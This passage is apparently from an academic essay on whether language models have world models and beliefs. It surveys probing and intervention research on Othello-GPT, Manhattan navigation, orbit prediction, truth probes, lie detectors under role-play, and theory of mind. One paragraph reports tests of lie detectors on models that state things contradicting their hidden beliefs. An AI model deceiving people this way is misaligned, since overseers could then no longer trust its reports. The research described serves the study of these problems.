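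Shai, Marzen and colleagues (2024), in *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream*, tested whether networks trained on prediction carry such probabilities in their activations. A "belief state" is a set of probabilities, one for each hidden state of the source. Using this technical term doesn't settle whether a network believes anything. They trained small transformers, the type of network behind most language models, on strings from sources like the machine above. One source had three hidden states, so each belief state was three probabilities that add up to 1, which can be plotted as a point in a triangle. The points for all possible strings form a fractal.

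The network's activations at each position were lists of 64 numbers. Shai and colleagues fitted a linear map from these lists to the triangle, and the fractal appeared. To check that the fitting procedure had not created the fractal, they shuffled the belief states among the strings, and the fitted points collapsed into the centre of the triangle. A map fitted on a fifth of the data also worked on the rest.

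The two-state example can't show whether the network represents the hidden state or only the probability of the next token, because the probability of A and the probability of a "1" rise and fall together. But Shai and colleagues also used a source that prints two random bits and then a third that depends on whether the two were equal. A predictor of this source has 36 belief states, many of which give the same probabilities for the next bit but different probabilities for later ones. Distances between the activations matched distances between belief states closely (R² = 0.95, where 1 is a perfect fit) and matched differences in next-token predictions much less well (R² = 0.31). The network had therefore kept distinctions that would matter only later, though they showed up only in all the layers taken together, not in any single layer.

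Shai and colleagues showed that the information is present in the activations in an orderly form, but they did not alter the activations to test whether the network uses it. Their sources had at most five hidden states. They expect that a network trained on board games or natural language would have to compress its belief states, because these would have more dimensions than its activations could hold. They also note that infinitely many hidden mechanisms can produce exactly the same strings, which limits the whole argument from prediction. Training pushes a network towards the distinctions that affect later text, and the mechanism that produced the text may also contain distinctions that don't.

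### The board in Othello-GPT

To test whether a model uses information about a world as well as containing it, researchers need a world whose true state they can compute. *Emergent World Representations* (Li, Hopkins et al., 2022) uses the board game Othello. Two players, one with black discs and one with white, take turns placing a disc on an 8-by-8 board. A legal move must trap at least one of the opponent's discs in a straight line between the new disc and another of the player's own, and the trapped discs then change colour. A disc can change colour many times in a game, so a list of moves does not directly show which player holds each square.

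Li and colleagues trained an eight-layer network, Othello-GPT, to predict the next move in a game of Othello from the moves so far. Its vocabulary had 60 tokens, one for each square on which a player can place a disc, and its weights started random. Nothing in the data indicated that the tokens stood for squares, or that there was a board. They trained one version on 20 million games of random legal moves and another on four-fifths of about 140,000 championship games, keeping the rest for testing.

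In new games, the top prediction of the network trained on random games was an illegal move 0.01 per cent of the time, compared with 5 per cent for the network trained on championship games and 93 per cent for an untrained network. To rule out memorisation, Li and colleagues trained another network without any game that began with C5, one of the four possible opening moves. This removed a quarter of all possible games, but the network's top prediction was still illegal only 0.02 per cent of the time.

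The researchers then trained probes to read off whether each square was black, white or empty. Linear probes, which just compute weighted sums, were wrong more than 20 per cent of the time. Slightly more complex probes were wrong 1.7 per cent of the time at the best layer. A more complex probe might be working out the board itself, but the same kind of probe was wrong about 26 per cent of the time on an untrained network, so the low error had to come mostly from the network's training.

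The strongest evidence comes from an intervention by Li and colleagues. They changed the network's activations until the probe decoded a different colour for one square, let the network finish its computation, and compared its top predictions with the legal moves on the edited board. Measured against that board, the predictions averaged 2.68 errors (illegal moves included or legal moves left out) without the edit and 0.12 with it. The method worked just as well for boards that no sequence of legal moves could produce, where errors fell from 2.59 to 0.06. A network that relied on remembered sequences would have had none that led to those boards.

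In *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023) explained why the linear probes had failed. The network classifies discs by whether they belong to the player whose turn it is, rather than by colour, which makes sense because it has to predict both players' moves by the same rules. When they trained linear probes on "mine", "yours" and "empty", accuracy reached 99.6 per cent. They could then flip a disc in the network's representation of the board by adding a single vector to the activations at each layer, and this worked as well as the earlier, more elaborate edits. A negative result from a probe may therefore mean only that the researcher chose the wrong categories.

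Othello-GPT therefore has states that carry information about the board and affect its moves as that information should. The board determines which moves are legal, so Butlin's objection that training rewards predicting text rather than getting the world right has little force here. But Othello is an unusually favourable case, because the moves completely determine the board, and ordinary text never determines the facts it describes so completely.

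### Places and dates

Gurnee and Tegmark (2023), in *Language Models Represent Space and Time*, ran the names of nearly 40,000 places through Llama 2, a family of models trained on ordinary text, and trained linear probes to predict each place's latitude and longitude from the activations at the end of its name. For the largest model, with 70 billion weights, the probe's R² on places not used to train it was 0.91 for the whole world and 0.86 for the United States. It was only 0.36 for New York City, where the list included obscure schools and churches. Similar probes predicted when historical figures died (R² of 0.84) and when songs, films and books came out (0.89).

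Gurnee and Tegmark raise a good objection to their own result, which is that the model may record only which country a place is in. A probe could then learn from its training data where each country lies and put every town in the middle of the right one, so the geography would come from the probe. To test this, they kept whole countries out of the probe's training data. The error rose from 0.07 to 0.16, on a measure where random guessing scores 0.5. The probe tended to place a missing country in roughly the right direction from the others but not at its true position. They treat this as weak evidence that the models have spatial features of their own. The result does not rule out regional groupings that cross national borders.

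It is also unclear what the map represents, because a layout of places inside a model could come from word statistics. Writers tend to mention neighbouring places together, and earlier researchers had recovered rough positions from such statistics alone. Louwerse and Benesh did this for Middle-earth, using the text of *The Lord of the Rings*. Williams's worry about colours and capitals is the same.

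Some of the evidence concerns whether models use the information they encode. Gurnee and Tegmark found a single unit in a smaller Llama model whose activity rose with the release dates of songs, films and books. They gave the model a title and its creator followed by "was written in 19", held that unit at different values, and saw the predicted decade change. So the model draws on at least one of its records of time when it states a date. This is still far from a model of how the world works, because knowing places and dates isn't enough to predict what would happen if someone dammed a river. Gurnee and Tegmark say they have not found a dynamic causal model, only ingredients for one.

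### Rules of thumb

Othello-GPT cannot keep track of the board for a whole game as a human player would, by updating it after each move. Nanda and colleagues point out that this would take one layer for each of up to 60 moves, and the network has eight layers. Researchers who analysed the network in 2024 concluded, provisionally, that it computes the board with many separate rules, each covering a small part of it. One such rule might be that if a player has just moved to a particular square, and certain neighbouring squares were in certain states, then a particular disc has been flipped. The researchers called the result a "bag of heuristics", though they could not exclude a more compact procedure running alongside the rules.

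Nanda and colleagues had already found signs that the network uses shortcuts. From about the middle of the game, it often computes the legal moves before the layer where the complete board appears. Late in a game, most empty squares are legal moves, so the network may not need the whole board. Yet editing its internal board still changed its moves in late positions almost as reliably as before, so it seems to use the shortcuts in addition to the board.

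A state can represent the board, and later layers can use it, even if a messy set of heuristics produces it, so the heuristics do not seem to me to show that there is no world model. Human vision relies on shortcuts too. But each rule only has to have worked on the training data, so a patchwork of rules gives less assurance about unfamiliar cases than a general procedure would. We should expect a model built this way to fail on kinds of cases that its training data did not cover.

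### Manhattan with impossible streets

Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, devised tests for this kind of failure. The tests apply to worlds with a finite number of states and fixed rules for moving between them, much like Fodor's drinks machine. In such a world, two sequences that lead to the same state must allow the same continuations, while two that lead to different states must differ in at least one continuation, though the difference may appear only many steps later.

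So checking the next token alone is a poor test. Their example is a version of Connect Four in which players drop discs into seven columns until the whole grid is full. A program that picks a column at random, with no record of the board, always makes a legal move until a column fills up. If each column holds 1,000 discs, its move is certain to be legal in more than 99 per cent of positions.

Vafa and colleagues trained transformers on turn-by-turn directions through Manhattan, with origins and destinations from real taxi rides. Some learned from shortest routes and some from random walks through the streets. Each sequence named a starting point and a destination and then listed the turns. The model trained on shortest routes found the true shortest path between new pairs of places 97 per cent of the time. The two types of model did very differently on the further tests:

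| Test (1 is perfect) | Trained on shortest routes | Trained on random walks |
|---|---|---|
| Next turn is legal | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Probe reads off the current intersection | 0.91 | 0.99 |
| Same continuations after two routes to one state | 0.10 | 0.50 |
| Picks up the continuations that separate two states | 0.20 | 1.00 |
| Valid route, no detours | 0.99 | 0.99 |
| Valid route, random detour at 1% of turns | 0.69 | 0.99 |
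| Valid route, random detour at 50% of turns | 0.00 | 0.97 |

A probe correctly recovers the current location from the model trained on shortest routes at nine steps in ten, which by the usual standard means the model tracks location. But the model treats two ways of reaching the same place as if they led to different places, so a probe can be accurate even when the world model is badly incoherent.

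The test of two routes is strict, because a pair fails if the model accepts even one continuation after one route and rejects it after the other. Vafa and colleagues therefore also tried to draw the map that each model's routes implied. Even the map for the model trained on random walks had streets running in impossible directions and flyovers across other streets. They compared it with a map drawn from correct routes to which they had added random mistakes at the model's error rate. This second map was much closer to the real Manhattan, so random mistakes alone did not explain the model's errors. The same model still coped with detours at half of all turns, so an incoherent map does not always make navigation fragile.

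The training data made a large difference in Othello as well. The version of Othello-GPT trained on random games passed the tests of coherence, and its games stayed almost perfectly legal when the experimenters forced detours on it. The version trained on championship games failed at once. Good players and taxi drivers avoid most of the states they could get into, so a model that learns from them gets little practice in those states. People write with purposes too, which might be a reason to expect similar gaps in language models, but they also write about an enormous range of things, so the comparison doesn't settle whether language models have those gaps.

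### Orbits without gravity

A model with enough data might still find the laws behind what it predicts. Kepler described the planets' orbits accurately, and Newton later explained them with a law of gravitation that also applied to much else. In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) tested whether a transformer makes the same advance. They simulated ten million solar systems with Newton's laws and trained the transformer on the positions of the planets and their suns. Its predictions for new systems were very accurate, with an R² above 0.9999.

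Vafa and colleagues then fine-tuned the network, training it further on a small amount of new data, to predict the force on each planet. By Newton's law, this force is proportional to *m*₁*m*₂/*r*², where *m*₁ and *m*₂ are the masses of the planet and its sun and *r* is the distance between them. They reasoned that someone who had understood the orbits in Newton's way would learn to do this from a few examples. The network predicted the forces poorly. When the researchers searched for the formula that best described its answers, they got a different one for each of five samples of solar systems. One was cos(cos(2.19*m*₁)), which leaves out the distance. A comparison model given the true masses, positions and velocities recovered Newton's law every time.

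I am less sure than they are how much the choice of force shows. A planet's path hardly depends on its own mass, because a heavier planet is pulled more strongly but is also harder to move. The positions alone may therefore reveal very little about one of the two masses in the formula. But they do reveal the distance, and a network that had organised its predictions around gravity should at least have used it. The result also fits Shai and colleagues' theory. Kepler's description is enough to predict orbits, so learning about forces would have done little to improve the network's predictions during training.

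Vafa and colleagues applied the same method to Othello. They gave each board position an arbitrary label, 0 or 1, fine-tuned the network on a few examples, and checked whether it gave the same label to other games that led to the same position. A transformer already trained on Othello did no better at this than an untrained one (0.70 against 0.71). It was also worse at distinguishing different positions (0.62 against 0.84), and was especially likely to confuse positions that allowed the same next moves. When they fine-tuned networks of another design, Mamba, to output the whole board, the boards often contained mistakes but still allowed exactly the right legal moves, so the networks had recovered as much of the board as their original task required.

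This finding is compatible with a linear probe reading the board with over 99 per cent accuracy, because the two methods measure different things. A probe trained on many labelled games shows that the network contains the information. Fine-tuning on a few examples shows whether the network uses that information when it learns something new. A person who has learned the layout of a board can use it to answer any question about the board, but these networks could not do so.

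*From Kepler to Newton* (2026) returns to the orbit experiment and treats the reason for the failure as an open question. The network's design is probably part of the reason. Vafa and colleagues mention that in 2023 Lemos and others used a network with Newton's laws of motion built in to recover the law of gravitation from orbital data.

### Larger and newer models

Most of this evidence comes from small networks trained on one kind of sequence, where researchers can check the network against a known correct state. *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis* (Yuan and Søgaard, 2025) extended the Othello work to seven language models, including versions of Llama 2, Mistral and Qwen2.5. After training the models to predict Othello moves, the researchers could match their internal features to the board, without supervision, with up to 99 per cent accuracy. The features were also similar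 across models, which makes it much less likely that the board in Othello-GPT was a peculiarity of one network. These results do not address coherence, since the incoherent Manhattan models also had accurate records of location.

In 2024, Vafa and colleagues tested the coherence of general-purpose models with a puzzle about three people and three seats. Each statement, such as "Person A is sitting in seat 1", rules out some arrangements. GPT-4 solved every puzzle whose statements left only one possible arrangement. But when two sets of statements left the same arrangements open, it usually gave inconsistent answers about which further statements were possible, and scored 0.21. The best of the eight models on this test, Qwen 1.5 with 110 billion weights, scored 0.53.

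These scores are out of date, because the models are more than two years old and today's are far more capable. Newer models also usually write out their reasoning before they answer, and a model that lists the remaining arrangements can consult the list, whereas GPT-4 had to keep track of them in its activations. The incoherence may not have persisted at the same level, but better answers wouldn't show that newer models are coherent, because GPT-4's answers were already perfect on the puzzles it failed to represent coherently.

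### Three strengths of "world model"

People who disagree about whether language models have world models often have different claims in mind. The weakest claim is that a model has *local representations that it uses*, meaning that some of its states track particular facts, such as the colour of a square or the decade of a song, and its output depends on those states. The evidence for this claim is good. It is very strong for Othello-GPT and more limited for language models, where fewer findings include an intervention on the states.

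A stronger claim is that a model is *globally coherent*, meaning that its representations fit together into one structure, it treats every route to the same state alike, and it can apply what it has learned to new questions about the same domain. The version of Othello-GPT trained on random games came close to the first part of this on its original task. The Manhattan and orbit models fell well short, and the question is open for current large models. Knowledge doesn't seem to require full coherence. A person's mental map of her city has gaps and distortions, and two of her routes may imply different positions for the same church, yet she knows where the station is. Still, a system that got lost whenever a road was closed would have a weak claim to know the city.

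The strongest claim is that a system can *run its model offline*, working out what would happen before it does, and use the results to choose what to do. A driver does this when she hears that a bridge is closed and compares two other ways home before setting off. A system that never simulated a journey could still know where the bridge is, but it could not choose between routes by working out what would happen on each. Othello-GPT was trained to predict legal moves, not to win, so its training did not encourage anything similar. Editing its internal representation of the board shows what it would play in a different position, but the experimenters supplied that position. One theorem shows that sufficiently capable agents must contain a world model, but it assumes that the system already pursues goals competently. Researchers have also found some planning inside language models, which is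 as relevant to whether they have goals as to whether they model the world.

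## Do language models know or believe anything?

A model can represent something and use the representation without believing it. Keeping track of where Sherlock Holmes lives helps it continue a Holmes story, but a reader also keeps track of this without concluding that she could visit him in Baker Street. To believe something is to take it to be true. Philosophers call belief a *propositional attitude* because it is an attitude to a proposition, such as that Canberra is the capital of Australia. Supposing the same proposition for the sake of argument is a different attitude. For a functionalist, the two differ in what they do. A belief changes when the evidence changes and guides what the believer says and does wherever it is relevant, while a supposition guides her only as long as she is supposing it.

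### Four conditions

In *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, Herrmann and Levinstein (2024) propose four conditions that an internal state of a language model should meet to count as belief-like. They are looking for an internal mark that would distinguish the sentences a model treats as true from those it treats as false, and that the model would use to generate text. Suppose a researcher trains a probe to read this mark as a number between 0 and 1, then tries it on "Canberra is the capital of Australia" and "Canberra is not the capital of Australia".

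*Accuracy* requires the probe to give a high number to the plain sentence and a low one to its negation, and to do similarly well on other facts the model should have learned in training. One reason to ascribe beliefs to a model is to explain why it performs so well, and mostly false beliefs wouldn't explain that. But researchers can test accuracy only on settled facts, which share properties besides truth, such as being easy to check online or accepted by most Westerners. An accurate probe may be detecting one of those properties instead of truth.

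*Coherence* requires the two numbers to add up to about 1. "Australia's capital is Canberra" should get the same number as the original sentence, and "Canberra is the capital of Australia and Paris is in France" should get a number no higher than either half gets alone. Researchers can check coherence even on questions nobody knows the answer to, such as whether the Milky Way has an even number of stars. A coherent probe could still be measuring the wrong property, such as whether most Westerners would agree with a sentence, because their opinions are fairly coherent too.

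*Uniformity* requires the same probe to work for claims about cities, animals and arithmetic. Herrmann and Levinstein call this a pragmatic requirement. A model that tracked truth differently for each subject would have beliefs in some sense, but researchers would have no general way to find them. This condition seems the least important for deciding whether a model believes anything, since nobody would stop ascribing beliefs to a woman on learning that her brain stores geography and arithmetic in different formats.

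*Use* requires the model to rely on the mark as it would on a belief. If a researcher switches the mark on the Canberra sentence from true to false, the model should stop sending tourists there to see the national parliament. This is harder to test than the use of grammatical number, because the right change in behaviour depends on what the model is trying to do, and a liar needs accurate beliefs as much as an honest speaker does. In a simple version of the test, Samuel Marks and Max Tegmark asked models whether statements were true or false. By shifting the activations along a direction that seemed to encode truth, they could change which statements the models treated as true. But labelling statements is a narrow use, and Herrmann and Levinstein knew of no comprehensive tests across other tasks.

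### Truth probes and the word "not"

The conditions grew out of the failure of probes trained to tell true statements from false ones. Amos Azaria and Tom Mitchell had trained such probes on thousands of statements about animals, cities, inventions and other topics, with impressive results. In *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models*, Levinstein and Herrmann (2023) rebuilt the probes for a LLaMA model with 33 billion weights. On scientific facts, a topic left out of the training data, the probes were right 81 to 83 per cent of the time, depending on the layer. Levinstein and Herrmann then negated the statements, so that "The earth orbits the sun" became "The earth doesn't orbit the sun". Accuracy fell to between 37 and 41 per cent, below the 50 per cent or so expected from guessing.

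A score below chance means that the probes tended to classify a statement and its negation the same way. A probe that always did so, and classified 82 per cent of the plain statements correctly, would classify only 18 per cent of the negated ones correctly. The probes may have been responding partly to how well "earth", "orbit" and "sun" go together, which is much the same with or without "not". Levinstein and Herrmann then trained new probes on all the plain statements, including the scientific ones, and on 550 negated statements about companies. Accuracy on the negated scientific facts rose only to between 53 and 60 per cent.

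Bao, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Probing the Geometry of Truth*, attribute the failure to the model rather than the probes. They trained simple probes on plain statements about six topics and tested them on the negations, using eight models from the Llama family. The probes failed on all six topics in Llama 2 with 7 billion weights, succeeded on four or five in the larger or newer models, and succeeded on all six in an instruction-following version of Llama 3.1 with 70 billion weights. Success meant only doing better than chance, so this is weak evidence of coherence in any one model, but the improvement with capability is clear. When the researchers gave a Llama model random weights, the same kinds of probe scored close to chance even on plain statements, which they had separated perfectly in the trained model, so the probes were not creating the distinction themselves.

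The result can also change from layer to layer. Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026), in *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, trained probes on plain statements about cities at every layer of a 32-layer Llama model. At layers 4 to 10, the probes ranked negated statements almost exactly backwards, with the false ones above the true ones. Probes at the middle layers handled both kinds of statement well. The early layers seem to mix up truth with whether a sentence is affirmative or negative, and later processing separates them. This can't explain Levinstein and Herrmann's result, because they probed layers near the end of their network. A more likely explanation is that their model was less capable.

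Poulis and colleagues also found that truth directions became less reliable when a model had to work something out, such as whether (37 + 15)/(12 − 8) = 13, or how many cities on a list are in Germany. This is less damaging than the trouble with negation, because a person has no opinion about such a sum until she has done it. A weak truth signal may likewise mean only that the model hasn't formed a belief. The models in this study were also small, with at most 9 billion weights.

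### Whose belief is it?

If a developer tells a model that it is a staunch flat-earther, it will say that the Earth is flat. Internally, it might still mark that sentence as false, as an actor knows that her lines are false, or it might mark the sentence as true because its character believes it. In *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026) collected 8,916 answers from three models, which spoke either as an ordinary assistant or as one of 15 characters, including a Ptolemaic astronomer, a medieval physician and a Party member from *Nineteen Eighty-Four*. They defined a model's *default belief* as what it consistently says as a helpful assistant with no incentive to lie.

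In their harder test, they had the character give both true and false answers, so that a probe could not use the preceding instructions to tell them apart. Many of the eight existing probes they tried failed. To find out why, they built cases that separated truth from features that usually accompany it. In one, they asked for the sum of 7 and 6 in square brackets and compared the answers "(13)" and "[11]". A probe that favours "[11]" is tracking whether the answer follows the instruction, not whether it is true. Every existing probe failed at least one test of this kind. A new probe, trained on elementary facts and on answers that broke an instruction, passed them all and was also the best at separating truth from falsehood under role-play.

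So some record of the default stance seems to survive when a model plays a part. It may not survive for long, since von Klinski and colleagues cite work from the same year by Lampinen and others in which representations of truth changed greatly over a conversation. The definition of default belief also assumes that the model believes what the assistant says. But the assistant is also a character, the one that post-training made the model usually play. If the representations of truth changed freely with the character, it would be more natural to ascribe beliefs to the characters than to the network.

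*Did you lie?* (Cooney, 2026) tested lie detectors on 13 models with hidden beliefs that contradicted what they said. Cooney confirmed these beliefs by reading the reasoning the models wrote before answering. Detectors that used activations or output probabilities had done well when a prompt told a model to lie, but did much worse on these models. A judge that read the written reasoning scored 0.82, where guessing would score 0.5, partly because Cooney had selected beliefs that showed up in that reasoning. He concludes that current detectors cannot support confident claims about what a model believes.

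### Degrees of belief

A model might be more confident that Paris is the capital of France than that Canberra is the capital of Australia. Philosophers call a degree of confidence a *credence*. Geoff Keeling and Winnie Street argue that when scientists ascribe credences to language models, we should take them to mean it literally. But they also think that even if models have credences, most of what scientists say about those credences could be false, because the usual measurements may not track them.

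One measurement is the probability the model gives to an answer. If it gives "Canberra" 0.7 as the next token after a question, much of the other 0.3 may belong to "The", as in "The capital is Canberra", so the figure partly reflects style. Researchers can also ask a question many times and count how often the answers agree. The rate of agreement depends on how randomly the program picks tokens, which researchers can adjust without changing the model. They can also ask the model for a percentage, but it produces this as it produces any other text, and may write "90 per cent" because that is what people tend to write.

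An economist can test which outcome a person thinks is more likely by letting her choose between a dollar if it rains and a dollar if it snows. Herrmann and Levinstein point out that a language model can't collect its winnings and might not care about money if it could. Language agents may offer a partial substitute for bets, since a researcher can see how much effort an agent spends checking a fact before relying on it.

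### Lasting beliefs and passing judgements

Probes read activations, so at best they reveal how a model represents a sentence while processing it. Most of a person's beliefs are inactive at any given time. She believes that Paris is the capital of France even when she is asleep. In *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence*, Chalmers (2025) calls attitudes that persist like this *dispositional* and those active at a given time *occurrent*. He suggests that in a neural network, the weights encode dispositional attitudes and the activations encode occurrent ones.

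The distinction is part of a programme Chalmers calls *propositional interpretability*, which aims to explain AI systems by their attitudes to propositions. Researchers need to know the proposition as well as the concepts active in a system, because "Kill humans" and "Don't kill humans" involve the same concepts. They also need to know the system's attitude to the proposition, since a system could expect a war or aim to bring one about. Chalmers hopes that researchers will eventually build a *thought logger*, a program that lists another system's attitudes as they arise. In his small example, the log of a chess program records the goal of winning, a judgement with credence 0.8 that a certain queen move will win, and then the goal of making that move. Existing methods are far from this. Researchers using ordinary probes need a new probe for each proposition and have to think of the proposition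 beforehand.

In 2022, Kevin Meng and colleagues looked for a lasting belief in a model called GPT-J. They gave it the words "The Eiffel Tower is in", scrambled the activations for the tower's name so that it no longer answered "Paris", and then restored the original activations a piece at a time. Apart from the very end of the network, restoring the activations in a certain middle layer did most to bring "Paris" back. When they altered that layer's weights so that the model answered "Rome", it also advised people who wanted to see the tower to fly to Rome. Unlike a change to one of Blockhead's entries, this one change affected the answers to different questions, as a change of belief should.

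The effects of such an edit do not reach far enough, though. Chalmers reports that a model edited to place the Eiffel Tower in Rome does not complete "Rome has a tower called" with "the Eiffel Tower", and that the method treats "cheese" and "fromage" as separate. Stephen Stich argued in 1978 that beliefs differ from other states that carry information because we can use beliefs in reasoning about almost anything. The visual system uses shading to work out the shapes of objects, for example, but we cannot use most of that information as a premise. By this standard, the edited fact about the tower falls somewhere between a belief and these other states.

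Editing a model from outside may connect a fact to others less well than ordinary training does. Models that write out their reasoning can also work around poor connections, because every later step can use a fact once it is in the text. But this helps only if something leads the model to write the fact down.

Grace Helton's *If You Can't Change What You Believe, You Don't Believe It* (2020) raises a different difficulty for the view that a model's beliefs are in its weights. Helton argues that people are rationally obliged to revise their beliefs when they meet strong counter-evidence, and that nobody can be obliged to do what they cannot do. She concludes that a state its owner cannot revise is not a belief, though it may be something like a supposition. If a deployed model's beliefs are in its fixed weights, no evidence from a user can change them, so by Helton's argument they are not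 beliefs.

The natural reply is that models learn within a conversation. A model told that Australia has moved its capital to Perth can answer later questions accordingly. The change can also appear in the model's internal states. *Truth-value judgment in language models* (Schouten and colleagues, 2024) placed an affirmed or negated premise before the sentence being probed and found that this could shift the probe's output. The revision is lost when the conversation ends, unless the model is part of an agent that keeps notes. But Helton requires the ability to revise a belief, not to retain the revision, and a person with severe amnesia can still change her mind even if she soon forgets it.

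It is less clear that the change counts as *revision*. A model will also change its answers to fit a story's premise, but that would be supposing rather than believing. The difference should show in how the model responds to evidence. If it changes its answers more for an official announcement than for an anonymous rumour, and drops the new answer when the announcement proves to be a hoax, it meets Helton's requirement.

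### Starting from what models do

Some philosophers think that studying a model's internals is the wrong place to start. In *Going Whole Hog*, Cappelen and Dever (2025) start from the observation that when someone asks ChatGPT for the capital of France, it understands the question and answers it. They then argue that anything that answers a question has a belief about the answer and an intention to give it, and that these come with further beliefs and intentions. They conclude that ChatGPT is a complete cognitive agent. They say they are not functionalists, and they deny that studying a model's mechanisms can reveal its mental states.

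Cappelen and Dever's arguments work against some quick dismissals. Critics often say that a language model is "just autocomplete", but even if it is a kind of autocomplete, it may be other things too, as Michael Jordan is a basketball player without being *just* a basketball player. The argument from ChatGPT's answers is less convincing, because "answer" has a weaker sense, in which a calculator answers sums and Blockhead answers questions about France. If answering requires a belief, we can't tell that ChatGPT answers just by observing it. If answering doesn't require a belief, we can observe that ChatGPT answers, but it doesn't follow that it has a network of beliefs. Cappelen and Dever insist that such descriptions are literal, neither loose talk nor pretence. But a person can mean "the calculator answered" literally without ascribing any beliefs to it.

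Grzankowski, Keeling and colleagues (2025) defend a more cautious starting point in *Deflating Deflationism*. If a pen-pal's letters over many years show a coherent view of the world, we assume the writer has a mind until we find a reason to doubt it. The paper proposes the same default for chatbots, then examines two kinds of argument for giving it up.

One kind of argument is based on failures. If a model succeeds at a task but fails at a slight variation, perhaps it lacks the ability it seemed to have. Grzankowski and colleagues reply that a failure counts against an ability only if nothing else explains the failure equally well. Models used to miscount the letter *r* in "strawberry" because they receive the word as a few tokens rather than as separate letters. People fail in peculiar ways too. When asked how many animals of each kind Moses took on the Ark, many answer "two", although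 they know that it was Noah.

The other kind of argument appeals to a model's origins. Training on human text rewards a model for writing what a believer would write, whether or not it believes anything, so its fluent writing is weaker evidence of a mind than a pen-pal's letters would be. This is a good reason to treat the default ascription of beliefs as tentative, but inferring that models lack beliefs would repeat the redescription fallacy. Grzankowski and colleagues conclude that people may reasonably ascribe belief and desire to chatbots, but they urge more caution about consciousness, which is a more demanding notion.

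Friedman and Duede (2026), in *Interpretability (Propositional and Mechanistic) Needs Behavior*, also put behaviour first, but for them this means a programme of experiments. They object that Herrmann and Levinstein's conditions do not separate belief from *acceptance*, a state the philosopher Michael Bratman described. To accept something is to treat it as true for practical purposes. A builder preparing a budget may accept that materials will cost more than she really expects, because running out of money would be worse than having some left over. An acceptance can be accurate, cohere with other acceptances, occur in many domains and guide behaviour. But it varies with what is at stake, while a belief responds to evidence and stays much the same across contexts.

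A probe trained on a single list of true and false statements could not detect this difference. To find it, researchers would have to vary the stakes while holding the evidence fixed, then vary the evidence while holding the stakes fixed, and observe the model's behaviour each time. They could also run probes in each situation, and Friedman and Duede want to combine probing with behavioural tests. The role-play experiments already do something similar.

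### When is a right answer knowledge?

Knowledge requires true belief, and the traditional analysis adds that the believer must have a justification for it. Edmund Gettier showed in 1963 that justified true belief is not enough. For example, someone who looks at a stopped clock at a moment when it happens to be right has a true belief about the time and a decent reason for it, but she doesn't know the time. One popular remedy, reliabilism, requires that the belief come from a process that usually produces true beliefs.

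Suppose a model names capitals by word co-occurrence alone, so that it is right about France but answers "Sydney" for Australia. Its correct answer about France seems lucky, like a stopped clock showing the right time. A model that has learned which cities are capitals, and uses that information to answer, has a better claim to knowledge even where the two models give the same answer. For a reliabilist, then, whether a model knows something depends partly on the mechanism behind its answer. Philosophers who require believers to be able to justify their beliefs will object that a model usually can't give the source of a fact it learned, though most people have also forgotten where they learned that Paris is the capital of France.

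Beckmann and Queloz (2025), in *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models*, distinguish three levels of understanding by the mechanisms involved. One is *conceptual understanding*, in which a model connects different presentations of the same thing. Researchers at the AI company Anthropic found a pattern in its model Claude 3 Sonnet that became active for pictures of the Golden Gate Bridge and for descriptions of it in several languages. When they amplified the pattern, the model brought unrelated conversations back to the bridge. Another is *state-of-the-world understanding*, the level closest to factual belief, in which a model links such concepts into facts, for instance that Michael Jordan is a basketball player.

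A model gains *principled understanding* when it learns a rule that connects many facts. Some networks first memorise their training examples and do badly on new ones, then suddenly do well on new ones after much more training. Their internal complexity falls at the same time, which suggests that a compact rule has replaced the memorised list. Such a rule can supply the reliability that knowledge requires, because the network gets new cases right for the same reason as old ones.

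Beckmann and Queloz still think that language models understand very differently from us, because a model may have several mechanisms working in parallel on the same task. One might be a general rule and another a shortcut that happens to work for common cases. A model could then know that 37 + 15 is 52 when the rule produces the answer but merely be right when the shortcut does, and the user couldn't tell which from the answer alone.

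## Do language models model other minds?

To predict text well, a language model has to track more than facts, because what people write depends on their beliefs and purposes. Even if it encodes the fact that the Earth is round, it will predict a flat-earther's next sentence badly unless it registers who is writing. Stories are harder still, because what a character believes can differ from what is true in the story. *Agentic Large Language Models* (van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues, 2026) uses "Little Red Riding Hood" as one example. Its plot depends on the girl not knowing that the wolf has eaten her grandmother and taken the grandmother's place in bed. Psychologists call the ability to work out what others believe, want or feel, and to reason from it, a *theory of mind*.

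### The speaker behind the text

The computer scientist Jacob Andreas (2022), in *Language Models as Agent Models*, treats writing as a process with three steps. A person has beliefs *B* and desires *D*, these lead her to form an intention *I* to communicate something, and the intention leads to an utterance *U*. A language model learns from the utterances alone, whose probability is a sum over all the states of mind that could have produced them:

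*p*(*U*) = Σ *p*(*U* | *I*) *p*(*I* | *B*, *D*) *p*(*B*, *D*)

Andreas claims that models trained on such text, in predicting the next word, sometimes infer a rough and partial representation of the beliefs, desires and intentions of whoever produced the text, and of other people it mentions. He also claims that these representations affect the model's output as a writer's state of mind affects her words. Suppose a text begins "The best evidence that rutabagas are sentient is that". Hardly anyone has written such a text, so to continue it plausibly a model needs some representation of what else a person with this belief would think.

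Andreas demonstrated the idea with an artificial encyclopedia. A third of its authors believed one list of statements, a third believed another, and a third believed both, contradictions included. Each article consisted of ten statements by a single author, with no byline. Andreas trained a small network on 10,000 articles, then used a probe to guess the type of author from the activations at the fifth position in new articles. The probe was right 98 per cent of the time. If each position holds one statement, the lists do not overlap, and the third type of author draws on both equally, no reader could do better. The best guess fails only when an author of the third type takes their first five statements from one list, which happens in 1 in 16 of their articles, or about 2 per cent of the encyclopedia.

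When Andreas started the network from the average activations for the first type of author, it wrote like that type 89 per cent of the time and like the third type the rest of the time. The encyclopedia contradicts itself, so the network could not learn one consistent set of beliefs from it. But it learned that each article has one author, and it used what it inferred about that author when writing.

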